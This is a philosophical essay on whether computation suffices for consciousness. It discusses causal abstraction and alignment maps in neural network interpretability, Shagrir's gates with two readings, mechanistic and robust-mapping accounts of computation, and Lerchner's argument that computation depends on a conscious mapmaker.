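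## Can any neural network be read as running any algorithm?

Researchers can come close to taking an artificial neural network apart and testing its pieces one by one against an algorithm, which nobody can do with a rock. Such a network is a program that passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron adds up the numbers it receives from the layer before, giving some more weight than others, and applies a fixed rule to the total to get its activation. Training sets the weights, so even the people who built a network usually don't know what procedure it has learned. But they can read any activation, change it and see what the network does next.

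Interpretability researchers use experiments like these to work out which algorithm a network runs. To do this, they need a definition of running an algorithm. In 2025, a group of them proved that a leading definition is far too permissive. Their work is about understanding networks, not consciousness, so any lesson for computational functionalism is an inference.

### Two checks and a comparison

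Geiger, Harding and Icard explain the definition with a puzzle that psychologists use to test abstract thinking. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. If one pair is two diamonds and the other is two smiling faces, the answer is yes, because the pictures within each pair match. The answer is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because neither pair matches. For two diamonds and a smile with a frown, the answer is no, because only the diamonds match. Humans and chimpanzees can solve the puzzle, but pigeons have not solved it.

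One algorithm for the puzzle is a circuit with four inputs. A variable B1 records whether the first two inputs are the same, and B2 records whether the last two are. The output, C, is "yes" if B1 and B2 have the same value.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts it off from whatever normally determines it. If we hold B2 at "same", the second pair of pictures no longer affects it, and C depends only on the first pair. In an interchange intervention, we set B2 to the value it takes in another run with different pictures.

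Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that solves the puzzle when each picture is a 0 or a 1. Its first layer has two neurons for each pair. One subtracts the second input from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and each outputs 0 if the result is negative. Both activations are 0 if the pair matches, and one is 1 if it doesn't. The rest of the network turns these four activations into an answer. We can map B1 to the first two neurons and B2 to the other two, and read each as "same" when its two activations are equal.

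To test the mapping, we run the network on two sets of inputs and copy the last two activations from the second run into the first.

| | Inputs | B1 | B2 | First-layer activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 1, 1, 1, 0 | same | different | 0, 0, 1, 0 | no |
| Second run | 1, 0, 1, 1 | different | same | 1, 0, 0, 0 | no |
| First run after copying | 1, 1, 1, 0 | same | same | 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes |

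Both original outputs are "no", but after the copying the network outputs "yes". The circuit does the same if we copy B2 from the second run. If the network and the circuit agree without intervention and after every intervention of this kind, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network. Chalmers required something similar of his combinatorial-state automata, whose parts must produce the right result from every combination of their states.

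Networks that learn the puzzle through training are less tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that in one of these, an earlier search found no way to divide the neurons into groups that matched B1 and B2. The match appeared only after the researchers described the layer in new coordinates. Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 1. We can also describe them by their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. This adds no information, but it gives us different things to intervene on. To raise the sum to 6 without changing the difference, we change the activations to 4 and 2. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the rule that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates an alignment map. The map has to be reversible because, after an intervention, the researcher converts the coordinates back into activations and lets the network continue running.

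### With any map allowed

Sums and differences are linear functions, and most researchers use only linear alignment maps, though the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map may be as complicated as we like, then for any network and any algorithm that together meet five conditions, there is a map that makes the match perfect.

One condition is that we could put all the possible inputs in a numbered list, as we could with every text or every digital image of a given size. Another is that different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Each layer must also be able to lead to every possible output, given suitable activations. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables into its layers in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer. Finally,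 the network must already give the same output as the algorithm for every input.

"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm for the task the network already performs, so a network that translates French does not count as running a chess algorithm. Putnam's claim about automata with inputs and outputs had the same limit, but his mapping covered only the inputs the system received. The new theorem covers all inputs, as well as interventions inside the network that set internal values to ones some run could produce.

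The proof depends on the fact that there are more real numbers than items in any numbered list. The activation patterns that actual inputs can produce in a layer fit in such a list, so the alignment map can make every new coordinate take a different value for each pattern. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, and the input determines what value B2, or any variable of any other algorithm, should have.

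Suppose we copy one coordinate from another run, so that it identifies the second input while the rest identify the first. If this mixture never occurs when the network runs undisturbed, whoever builds the map can choose which activations it converts back into. The builder works out what the algorithm would output for the mixture and picks activations that make the network output the same thing. There are always enough suitable activations, because more patterns lead to each output than the list can use up. The builder then does the same for the next layer.

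Each coordinate is like one of Chalmers's ever-growing notebooks, except that a real number has room for endless digits. A chip stores only a few digits of each activation, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to any network that anyone has run. The proof also requires very little of the network, which only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. The builder consults the algorithm to decide what each mixture should lead to, much as Scheutz looked up each step in the automaton's table to label the inside of his wall.

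### Untrained networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could find such maps in practice. They chose some coordinates to stand for the algorithm's variables, copied their values from one run into another, and trained the alignment map until the network's output matched the algorithm's. They then tested the map on new examples and measured interchange-intervention accuracy, the percentage of tests in which the network's output after the copying matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding change.

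The researchers compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so the only choice is which neurons go with which variable. Linear maps can also rotate a layer's coordinates. For non-linear maps, they used a second neural network, built to be reversible, and varied its size.

Their first task was the two-pair puzzle, with each picture replaced by a list of four numbers. They trained a network with 16 neurons per layer until it got more than 99% of answers right. The identity map generally scored worst. Linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where the two checks take place. With non-linear maps this pattern disappeared, and scores were close to perfect in every layer. They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps still scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. As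 training went on, simpler maps gradually scored higher.

No kind of map worked for one algorithm, which copies the first picture into a variable and then works out the answer directly. All its scores stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for it. Geiger and colleagues stress how difficult it is to find the maps that the theorem guarantees. That is a fair point about this algorithm, but there was little difficulty in finding non-linear maps for the circuit with two checks.

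The second task used language models, which predict how a text continues. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. The researchers tested it on several open Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the maps scored 100% in models with random weights.

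The largest of these models began to get the names right after about 3,000 steps of training. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later. Linear maps came close only once training was complete, and their scores roughly followed the model's own ability, which is some reason to trust them more. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have been supplying part of the answer.

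An untrained model cannot do the task, so the map must have learned it. Without an intervention, converting the activations into new coordinates and back changes nothing, and the model still fails. It gives the right names only when the researchers copy values from another run. Causal abstraction also requires the model to match the algorithm without interventions, so the untrained model doesn't implement the algorithm even under the permissive definition. The result is therefore better evidence of what the maps can do than of what random networks compute.

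*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares findings of this sort to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the people's emotions. The paper recommends testing any explanation of a network against explicit alternatives. For the language models, one alternative is that the match with the algorithm comes from the map rather than the network, and the results from untrained models show that this can happen.

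### What happens with new inputs

According to Sutter and colleagues, the theorem shows that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks store information. If we allow only linear maps, the proof no longer works. But some small networks trained to repeat sequences store them non-linearly, so allowing only linear maps would hide what those networks compute. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

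Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive view that a network implements an algorithm if some alignment map, however contrived, makes the interventions match. With such a map, one can control the network and predict what it would do if any of the algorithm's variables were different. They think our reluctance to say that the network *really* runs the algorithm comes from our standards for good explanations.

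They illustrate this with a second circuit for the puzzle. One part, D1, checks whether the first two pictures match. Another, D2, computes the final answer from all four pictures in a single step, and the output copies it. No part of this circuit checks the second pair on its own, but the second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 agree, so we can recover B2 from them and translate this circuit into the original one. The interventions become awkward because, to set B1 to "same", we have to fix D1 and also replace D2 with a part that checks only the second pair. Geiger and colleagues count this as an implementation of the original circuit, but agree that we might not want to use it to explain how someone solved the puzzle.

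They say a good explanation should extend to new cases. Suppose a child has solved the puzzle with shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child has learned the algorithm with two separate checks, the child should also be able to solve the puzzle with shapes and arrows, because the check on the second pair can take arrows as easily as faces. If the child fails, whatever stands for B2 in the child's head recorded only whether two faces matched.

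The experiment with Juana and Kristi gives this requirement some support. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored badly on sentences with other names. Geiger and colleagues also cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two others, and the unfamiliar versions used Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

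But for a theory of consciousness, the requirement is weaker than it looks. If a network handles every name correctly, the theorem provides a map that works for every name. The map that failed on the new names was one that researchers had learned from a limited sample. Asking whether we could work out the whole map from part of it is close to asking how simple the map is, which raises the earlier difficulties about simplicity again. Geiger and colleagues add that what makes an explanation good depends on the goals and knowledge of the people who want it, but whether someone has a toothache doesn't depend on those.

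They also want explanations to predict how a system will change if it learns more. A contrived map fits one fixed set of weights and might well stop working after a little more training. Whether it would depends on the network, not on who is observing it. Still, it would be strange if a person's present toothache depended on what they would learn later, just as it was strange for it to depend on Maudlin's idle machinery.

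### Does a network have variables of its own?

Geiger and colleagues suggest that the best explanations use variables "native" to how the system works. Neurons are the obvious candidates. Each neuron applies its rule to its own total input, while the sum of two activations has no effect on the network unless a later neuron calculates it. If this makes neurons the network's native variables, there is an objective reason to prefer the identity map.

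For years, most interpretability researchers thought individual neurons were poor units of analysis because many seemed to do unrelated jobs. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Many apparent oddities turn out to be extensions of a single job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

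Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what we regard as one concept. Someone has to decide whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are the same concept, and the network itself doesn't determine the answer. The effects of switching neurons off are less open to interpretation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a related model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. They set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those sub-networks to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single dominant function, though some do have several.

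The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. To keep error from rising by more than 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons for each word or word fragment, and the largest needs about 286,000. Even if each of these neurons has a clear function, an algorithm with 286,000 active variables is much more complex than one with two checks and a comparison.

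In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about John the Evangelist. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

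These findings make it more plausible that neurons are good units for describing a large language model, but they don't show that an algorithm's variables always correspond to neurons or groups of neurons. In the small network that Sutter and colleagues trained on the puzzle, the identity map did badly and rotated coordinates did much better. Someone who insists on neurons would have to say that this network doesn't run the circuit with two checks. That could be true, since a network might solve the puzzle another way, but we can't tell from its correct answers.

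### From networks to toothaches

Any lesson the theorem has for functionalists concerns behaviourism more than rocks. A rock doesn't produce the right outputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Suppose, though, that a network behaves exactly like a person with a toothache and meets the theorem's other conditions. If every alignment map counts, the network implements every algorithm that would produce this behaviour and fit inside the network. If running one of those algorithms is enough for a toothache, the network has a toothache, whatever procedure it learned in training. Requirements about counterfactuals and interventions don't prevent this, as long as a "part" may be any reversible function of a whole layer.

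Chalmers can reply that he requires each part to occupy its own physical region, while each coordinate in the proof is spread over an entire layer. This requirement excludes the contrived maps, but it also excludes the rotated coordinates that researchers often need to find an algorithm in a trained network. If brains also store information in overlapping patterns, the requirement might exclude the computation that was supposed to make people conscious. Sprevak had already used the example of radio frequencies to argue that parts need not be in different places.

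A functionalist who appeals to neurons has to deal with a step that interpretability researchers can take for granted. Geiger and colleagues define implementation as a relation between two causal models, so somebody first has to describe the physical system as a causal model. In their examples, the network is already such a model, with its neurons marked out. But an artificial neuron, unlike a neuron in a brain, is not a separate physical part of the machine. The same circuits on a chip calculate one neuron's activation and then another's, and the results may go to different places in memory each time. The claim that a machine's natural units are its neurons therefore presupposes that the machine implements the network. There is a good case that it does, because a short, fixed rule for reading the memory recovers the activations on every run. But that case depends on the rule being simple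 and reliable, and evidence about what individual neurons do doesn't strengthen it.

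## If contrived mappings are excluded, does one computation remain?

A functionalist can require mappings to be short, fixed and reliable, and to put only similar physical conditions under one label. Under these requirements, Putnam's rock implements nothing complicated. But a device can have two mappings that meet them, and the requirements give no reason to prefer either. Philosophers call it computational indeterminacy when one system implements several different computations and no physical fact singles one out. Shagrir gives a small electronic example.

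### A gate with three voltage ranges

Shagrir's device has two input wires and one output wire, each carrying up to 10 volts. It emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, and less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5. For any other pair of inputs, it emits between 2.5 and 5 volts. In the table, 7, 3 and 1 volts represent the three ranges.

| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | Only above 5 counts as 1 | 2.5 and above counts as 1 |
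|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 5–10 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7 and 3 | 2.5–5 | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7 and 1 | 2.5–5 | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 2.5–5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 2.5–5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0–2.5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

With the threshold at 5 volts, the device is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the threshold at 2.5 volts, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Each reading is specified by one number, its threshold. Both readings hold for every possible input, and each label covers one unbroken range of voltages. The wires are separate, and their voltages can vary independently. The conditions that excluded the rock therefore exclude neither reading.

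### Renaming and regrouping

The adder with two input wires also had two readings, but they differed only in which range of voltages was called 1. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish this relabelling from regrouping the voltages. One of their examples is a slide rule, which adds lengths although its user reads the total as a product. Putting a length of 1 next to a length of 2 gives a length of 3. If we label each length x as 2^x, the same movement shows that 2 times 4 is 8.

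Functionalists can dismiss renaming by saying that experience depends on the physical effects, not on the labels. They can give the same answer to Lerchner's example of a series of voltages that someone could read as a Beethoven symphony or as share prices.

Regrouping voltages can change whether two wires are in the same state. If the inputs to Shagrir's device are 7 and 3 volts, the two wires are in different states when the threshold is 5 volts and in the same state when it is 2.5. Renaming the states can't do this, because two things that shared a name before will still share one afterwards. So a functionalist who ignores the labels and keeps only the pattern of sameness and difference may still be left with two patterns.

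Ma and Kanai require that whatever makes a system conscious stay the same when we rename its states. They also adopt the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's point that the way a mechanism processes voltages determines which ones belong in the same group. Shagrir's device poses a difficulty for this view because it processes voltages in a way that fits both groupings.

AND and OR are not the best pair for the argument, since exchanging 0 and 1 throughout turns each into the other. Someone who ignores which digit is called 0 and which is called 1 could say that the device contains the same pattern twice. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device that avoids this problem. Its output is in the top range when exactly one input is in the top range, in the bottom range when both inputs are in the bottom range, and in the middle range otherwise. If only the top range counts as 1, the device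 computes "one or the other but not both". If the middle range also counts as 1, it computes OR. Renaming the digits cannot turn one of these functions into the other, because the first gives 1 for two of the four pairs of input digits and OR gives 1 for three.

### Two minds in one circuit

Shagrir argues that if gates can have two readings, whole circuits can too. He describes a row of four gates. The first and third are AND gates at either threshold, and the second and fourth are the device in the table. The row performs four AND operations if the threshold is 5 volts, and AND, OR, AND, OR if it is 2.5. He requires the same threshold for every gate, so nobody can pick a convenient reading at each step. Memory can store voltages in the same ranges.

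He concludes that the laws of nature allow one system to implement both an automaton sufficient for a mind and, with the same gates and memory, another automaton just as large. If the second is also sufficient, the sufficiency thesis implies that the system has two minds. He has no proof of this, partly because nobody knows which automata would be sufficient, and he does not claim that ordinary objects are such systems.

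The construction needs a repair. A circuit complex enough for a mind presumably has to turn a 1 into a 0 somewhere, as happens when one neuron inhibits another. Suppose a device does this with the threshold at 5 volts. Inputs of 1 volt and 3 volts both count as 0, so both must produce an output above 5. With the threshold at 2.5, those inputs count as 0 and 1, but both outputs still count as 1, so the second computation can't distinguish the two inputs. One of Shagrir's examples has a similar fault. It is a gate that is supposed to compute "one or the other but not both" at the higher threshold and the opposite of AND at the lower one. Inputs of 7 and 3 volts would have to produce an output that was both above 5 and below 2.5.

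Dividing the voltages into four equal ranges solves the problem. If the ranges stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, every wire carries two digits, and an engineer can build gates that compute one function of the first digits and any other function of the second. The voltages that make the second digit 1 no longer form one continuous range, since 3 volts and 9 volts count as 1 while 6 volts counts as 0. This departs slightly from the similarity requirement, but far less than the rock's list of conditions does.

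Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter could have two minds. He suggested that a powerful future computer might have two if it ran two complex AI programs at once. This describes the four-range circuit well. Its two programs share wires, but we can change one program without disturbing the other. For example, lowering a wire from 3 volts to 1 changes its second digit but not its first.

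Shagrir also considers a circuit that implements the same automaton twice, in different states. This might be possible because his AND gates can be read in two ways. When both inputs are 3 volts, the inputs and output are all 0 on one reading and all 1 on the other. A large enough system might then have experiences of a red ball and a blue ball at the same time. The two experiences would belong to separate minds, which would not have to know about each other.

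Shagrir argues in *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012) that such results damage the sufficiency thesis. If the circuit controls a body whose muscles respond only to the first digits, the mind that depends on the second digits has no influence on the body, and many of its beliefs about what it is doing are false. It is not obvious how a person could tell which mind was theirs. Shagrir also thinks the result threatens the idea that the mental depends on the physical. A functionalist can reply that each mind depends on a different physical feature of the same wires.

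The result is odd, but it doesn't make consciousness observer-relative, because both minds would exist even if nobody had discovered either reading. Something outside the circuit matters only if we insist that the circuit has just one mind and that its own structure doesn't determine which. There is some reason to want a single mind, since the problem may extend beyond special gates. A system that implements a complex automaton usually implements simpler ones too. If a slightly simplified version of a person's computation is also enough for a mind, an ordinary brain already has several minds.

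### Selecting by mechanism

Piccinini's mechanistic account defines a computer as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate "a medium-independent vehicle according to a rule" (quoted in Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation*). A vehicle is something like a digit, and it is medium-independent because it could be a voltage in one machine and a water level in another. A thing's function is what it is for, as hearts are for pumping blood. Different philosophers have explained functions by design, evolution, learning or a system's dispositions.

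Piccinini determines which function a gate computes by looking at how the mechanism interacts with its immediate surroundings, such as a keyboard and display, or sensory receptors and muscle fibres. If Shagrir's gate drives a motor that starts only above 5 volts, it seems right to call it an AND gate. But if the motor turns slowly between 2.5 and 5 volts and quickly above 5, both readings of the gate remain possible, because "moving" could mean turning quickly or turning at all. Some mechanists, including Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, look beyond these immediate surroundings to the system's wider environment.

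Shagrir thinks this strategy can't save the sufficiency thesis. If the gate implements both automata and the surroundings determine which of them gives rise to a mind, then the automaton alone is not enough for a mind. He calls this position viable, but it gives up the thesis. The alternative is to count the surroundings as part of the automaton. If we define their states by their causal roles, we can regroup them as we regrouped the motor's speeds. If we define them by their physics, a robot with metal arms can never run the same computation as a person, but functionalists wanted to allow that it could.

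According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, two other mechanists, Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst, identify the computation with the most detailed grouping, which for these gates keeps all three ranges apart. This picks out a single computation without referring to a user or environment. Shagrir finds it ad hoc as a theory of minds. If some of a person's neurons turned out to distinguish three levels of input where we had thought they distinguished two, the person's most detailed automaton would not be the one we had thought sufficient for a mind. It would be strange to conclude that the person had no mind, since the simpler pattern is still there.

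### The robust mapping account

In their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Neal Anderson and Piccinini put a condition on the mapping, which they call physical-computational equivalence in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*. The physical states must carry exactly the same information about the course of the computation as the computational states they map onto. They argue that this rules out the arbitrary groupings behind triviality arguments and makes computation objective and determinate.

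Applied literally, the condition seems to exclude the AND and OR readings of Shagrir's gate and leave only the three-valued one. If an AND gate outputs 0, we can't tell whether its inputs were 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. But if Shagrir's device emits less than 2.5 volts, both inputs must have been below 2.5 volts, so both were 0. The voltage therefore carries more information about the computation than the digit does. The OR reading has the same problem, because an output above 5 volts shows that both inputs were 1.

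In the four-range circuit, by contrast, the difference between 6 volts and 9 volts affects only the second digit, which need not carry any information about the first computation, so both computations could qualify. Anderson and Piccinini say in their reply to Miłkowski's *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out* that physical features irrelevant to one computation may be relevant to another, and that a system can robustly implement both. The account therefore offers a principled way to distinguish a circuit that runs two programs from a gate that we have merely described in two ways, but it doesn't guarantee one computation per system.

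On this account, the physics of the system determines the computation. Anderson and Piccinini also define a stronger standard, which requires a plan that agents could follow to use the system for computing, but a system can compute without meeting it. If experience depended on robust implementation, a brain could be conscious without anyone interpreting or using it.

The condition may be too strict, though. Suppose a neuron fires when it receives a signal from either of two others, and its pulse is very slightly taller when both signals arrive. No other neuron responds to the height. If the height counts as part of the neuron's state, the neuron carries too much information to be an OR gate, and a difference that has no effect on the rest of the brain might prevent an experience. We could leave out the height as irrelevant, but then we need a reason not to leave out the difference between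 1 volt and 3 volts in Shagrir's circuit as well. The best reason is probably that the rest of the circuit responds to that difference. This makes a component's computation depend on what comes after it, at least within the system.

Anderson and Piccinini don't offer their account as a theory of consciousness. They think cognition involves computation, but that consciousness most likely also involves physical qualities, which they distinguish from causal powers. They argue that if experience were only a matter of structure and causal powers, there would be no experience. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, finds this argument too quick, because someone can deny that consciousness is what others take it to be without denying that it exists.

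### Selecting by meaning or use

Shagrir and Sprevak think that what a system's states represent determines what it computes. Shagrir distinguishes implementing from computing. On his view, the gate in the table implements both AND and OR, but in a given setting it typically computes only one of them, and what its states represent determines which one.

Shagrir illustrates this in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* with a robot arm that has pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. Its gate emits a high voltage if either input is high. In one arrangement, a high input voltage represents pressure, and the arm moves if either sensor detects any. In the other, a low input voltage represents pressure, and the arm moves only if both sensors detect it. Shagrir says OR explains the first arm's behaviour and AND explains the second's, although the gate is the same. This case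 involves only renaming, but we could build a similar one around the two thresholds.

Egan's *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* objects that the facts outside the gate are causal, not semantic. They concern how differences in voltage affect what the device does, and any talk of what the voltages represent is a gloss on this. Egan thinks the gate's computational description is determinate once we have specified how the gate responds to every voltage. An electrician could explain both arms without mentioning representation. But the gate responds the same way in both arms, so we can't infer from a complete list of its responses that it computes OR in one and AND in the other. We have to either add the wiring or say that the computation is simply what the list describes and that "AND" and "OR" are our names for it.

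If experience depends on content, whether it is observer-relative depends on where content comes from. Campero and colleagues cite Rosa Cao's view that a representation needs some downstream user. They note that this creates a difficulty for theories meant to explain consciousness by representation without making it depend on such users. If the user has to be an interpreter, consciousness is observer-relative after all. Content could instead come from causal relations between a system and its environment. Ma and Kanai accept such relations as observer-independent and reject only dependence on what an interpreter stipulates.

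Functionalists hoped to explain meaning, so they can't use content to choose how to group physical states. Computation and content together might still be enough for a mind, but Chalmers defended the thesis that the right computation is enough on its own. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, argue that indeterminacy leaves room for content to be causally relevant even if computation is insensitive to content. This would help explain how beliefs affect action, but it wouldn't make computation sufficient for having beliefs.

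A simpler objection to selecting a computation by its use is that the use may depend on someone's aims. Some philosophers think that scientists' explanatory aims determine which computation a system performs. Egan likewise appeals to how a cognitive capacity uses a computation to explain why deviant mappings don't make computational explanations trivial. These are reasonable ways to choose between explanations, and they don't imply that whether someone has a toothache depends on what a neuroscientist wants to explain. But a functionalist about experience needs a kind of use that doesn't depend on anyone's aims, and the obvious candidate is what a system's outputs actually drive.

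### Changing the motor

Suppose a sealed four-range circuit runs from 12:00 to 12:05. Its first digits go through a computation that is supposed to be enough for a toothache, and its second digits go through one that isn't. A cable connects the circuit to a motor that responds only to the first digit. At 12:02 a technician replaces the motor with one that responds only to the second. Nothing travels back along the cable, so the swap doesn't affect any voltage in the circuit. If the device that the outputs drive determines which computation the circuit performs, and experience depends on that computation, the toothache stops at 12:02.

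The motors might not behave differently. If the output wire stays at 9 volts, both digits are 1, so either motor would keep turning. They would differ only in what they would have done at another voltage. Maudlin's problem about idle machinery arises again, but here the machinery is outside the device. If the technician disconnects the cable, no motor selects either computation, and it is unclear whether the circuit should feel anything.

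The paralysed patient who feels the incision is close to this last case, because a drug has blocked the signals from nerves to muscles. So an experience can't depend on what the brain's outputs are controlling at that moment.

A mechanist can reply that the patient's nerves are still *for* moving muscles, even while the drug prevents it. If a function comes from evolution or design, the technician doesn't change the circuit's function at 12:02 either. No interpreter has to be involved, since evolution doesn't interpret anything. But then two circuits with identical parts and activity could differ in experience because of their histories, and it is hard to believe that a pain could be missing for this reason.

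Changing the wiring inside a device, however, can rule out a reading without appeal to a user, a designer or a history. Suppose that a wire in a circuit of Shagrir's three-range gates leads to a switch that gives 10 volts for anything above 5 and 0 volts for anything below. If the threshold is 2.5 volts, inputs of 3 volts and 7 volts are the same digit, but the switch turns the 3 volts into a 0 and the 7 volts into a 1. The lower threshold therefore no longer works for the circuit as a whole, while the higher one still does.

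Brains may contain many such switches, because a neuron's pulse is roughly all-or-nothing. This gives some reason to doubt that brains preserve two complete and very different computations in the same signals, though it doesn't settle how to group the timing or frequency of the pulses. Shagrir himself allows that physical systems may often implement only one automaton of a given size. Someone would have to build the four-range circuit on purpose. If Chalmers is right, replacing its motor would change which of its two minds moved the arm, but both minds would exist before and after 12:02.

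## Does computation exist only for a conscious interpreter?

A functionalist can accept that one circuit runs two programs, because both depend on voltages that exist whether or not anyone notices them. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a circuit doesn't run even one program by itself, because computation exists only where a conscious being has decided what the physical states stand for. If so, computation can't be what makes anything conscious, and no extra condition on mappings will change that. He also thinks we don't need a finished theory of consciousness to settle whether a program could be conscious, only an understanding of what computation is.

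### From voltages to symbols

Lerchner starts from a standard two-row diagram of implementation. In the bottom row, the laws of physics take a machine from a physical state p to another, p′. In the top row, the rules of a computation take an abstract state A to the next, A′. A mapping f connects the rows, so that f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. In the electronic adder, for example, p is two high input voltages and A is the digits 1 and 1. The wiring produces one high output and one low one, which f maps to 10, the same result that the rules of binary addition give for 1 and 1.

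The disputed premise is Lerchner's claim that the abstract states are concepts. A person forms the concept of red by seeing many red things and picking out what those experiences have in common. Software can also sort pictures into clusters, but he thinks a cluster is only a dense region in a space of numbers unless it is based on an experience of red. He concludes that the top row of the diagram exists only in the mind of someone who has had experiences, and that f is an association in that person's mind. He calls this person the mapmaker rather than the "observer" because the person both extracts concepts from experience and assigns physical tokens to them.

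Electronic circuits sort their own voltages, which one might raise as an objection. A memory cell, for example, settles near 0 or 5 volts and resists small disturbances. Lerchner accepts this as a physical fact, which he calls discretisation, but distinguishes it from alphabetisation, which is treating the settled states as members of a fixed set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. In his view, only a mapmaker can do that. He applies this argument to neural networks too, since a computer stores their activations as numbers from a finite set. He also applies it to analogue devices, since a clock is just moving metal until somebody takes an angle of its hands to mean three o'clock.

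He supports the distinction with a small change in voltage. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in a wire, but the computation hasn't changed, because the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. He concludes that the computation depends on the mapmaker's rules and not on the machine's physics. This doesn't follow, because many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, yet temperature depends only on the molecules. Whether an extra 0.1 volts makes a difference to the next transistor is also a fact about the transistor. To show that the physics doesn't fix the computation, Lerchner needs a case in which the physics stays the same and the computation changes.

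His "melody paradox" is meant to be such a case. A device steps through a fixed series of stable voltages. Under one mapping from voltages to meanings, the series is a melody, and under others it is the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices, or noise. Nothing about the voltages favours one mapping over another, so he concludes that the device performs no particular computation until a mapmaker chooses one.

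### Why the gate switches

Lerchner then distinguishes a computer's physical state, which he calls the vehicle, from what that state stands for, which he calls the content. He argues that only the vehicle causes anything in a computer. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would do the same if its symbols stood for nothing. He thinks people are different. When someone says "I am in pain", the words are moving air, and he holds that only something physical can move air. So if pain helps to cause the words, pain must be a physical state with causal powers.

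He attributes to functionalists the view that physics gives rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. He argues instead that certain physical processes constitute experience, that creatures with experience form concepts, and that computation arises only when some of those creatures assign tokens to their concepts and build machines to manipulate the tokens. On his account, explaining consciousness by computation would mean explaining it by something only conscious creatures can produce.

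Lerchner concludes that making a program larger or more complex will never make it conscious. He argues that giving it a robot body won't help either, because somebody calibrated the converter that turns the sensors' voltages into numbers, and the program handles only those numbers. He expects even artificial general intelligence to be a tool without experience, and worries more about people mistaking it for a conscious being than about its welfare. But he does not restrict consciousness to living things. He thinks an artificial system with the right physical dynamics could be conscious because of its physical constitution, not its program.

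The contrast between vehicle and content is hard to limit to machines. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, whatever anyone takes the firing to mean. If this independence from interpretation shows that content has no effect in a chip, it shows the same about a brain. Lerchner can answer that a person's pain consists of processes in their body and so has the causal powers of those processes. But a functionalist can say that pain consists of a certain organisation of neurons or voltages and has the causal powers of that organisation. Functionalists agree that the word "pain" on an engineer's diagram has no effect. The argument favours Lerchner only if we already accept that experience consists of something like metabolism and not of organisation.

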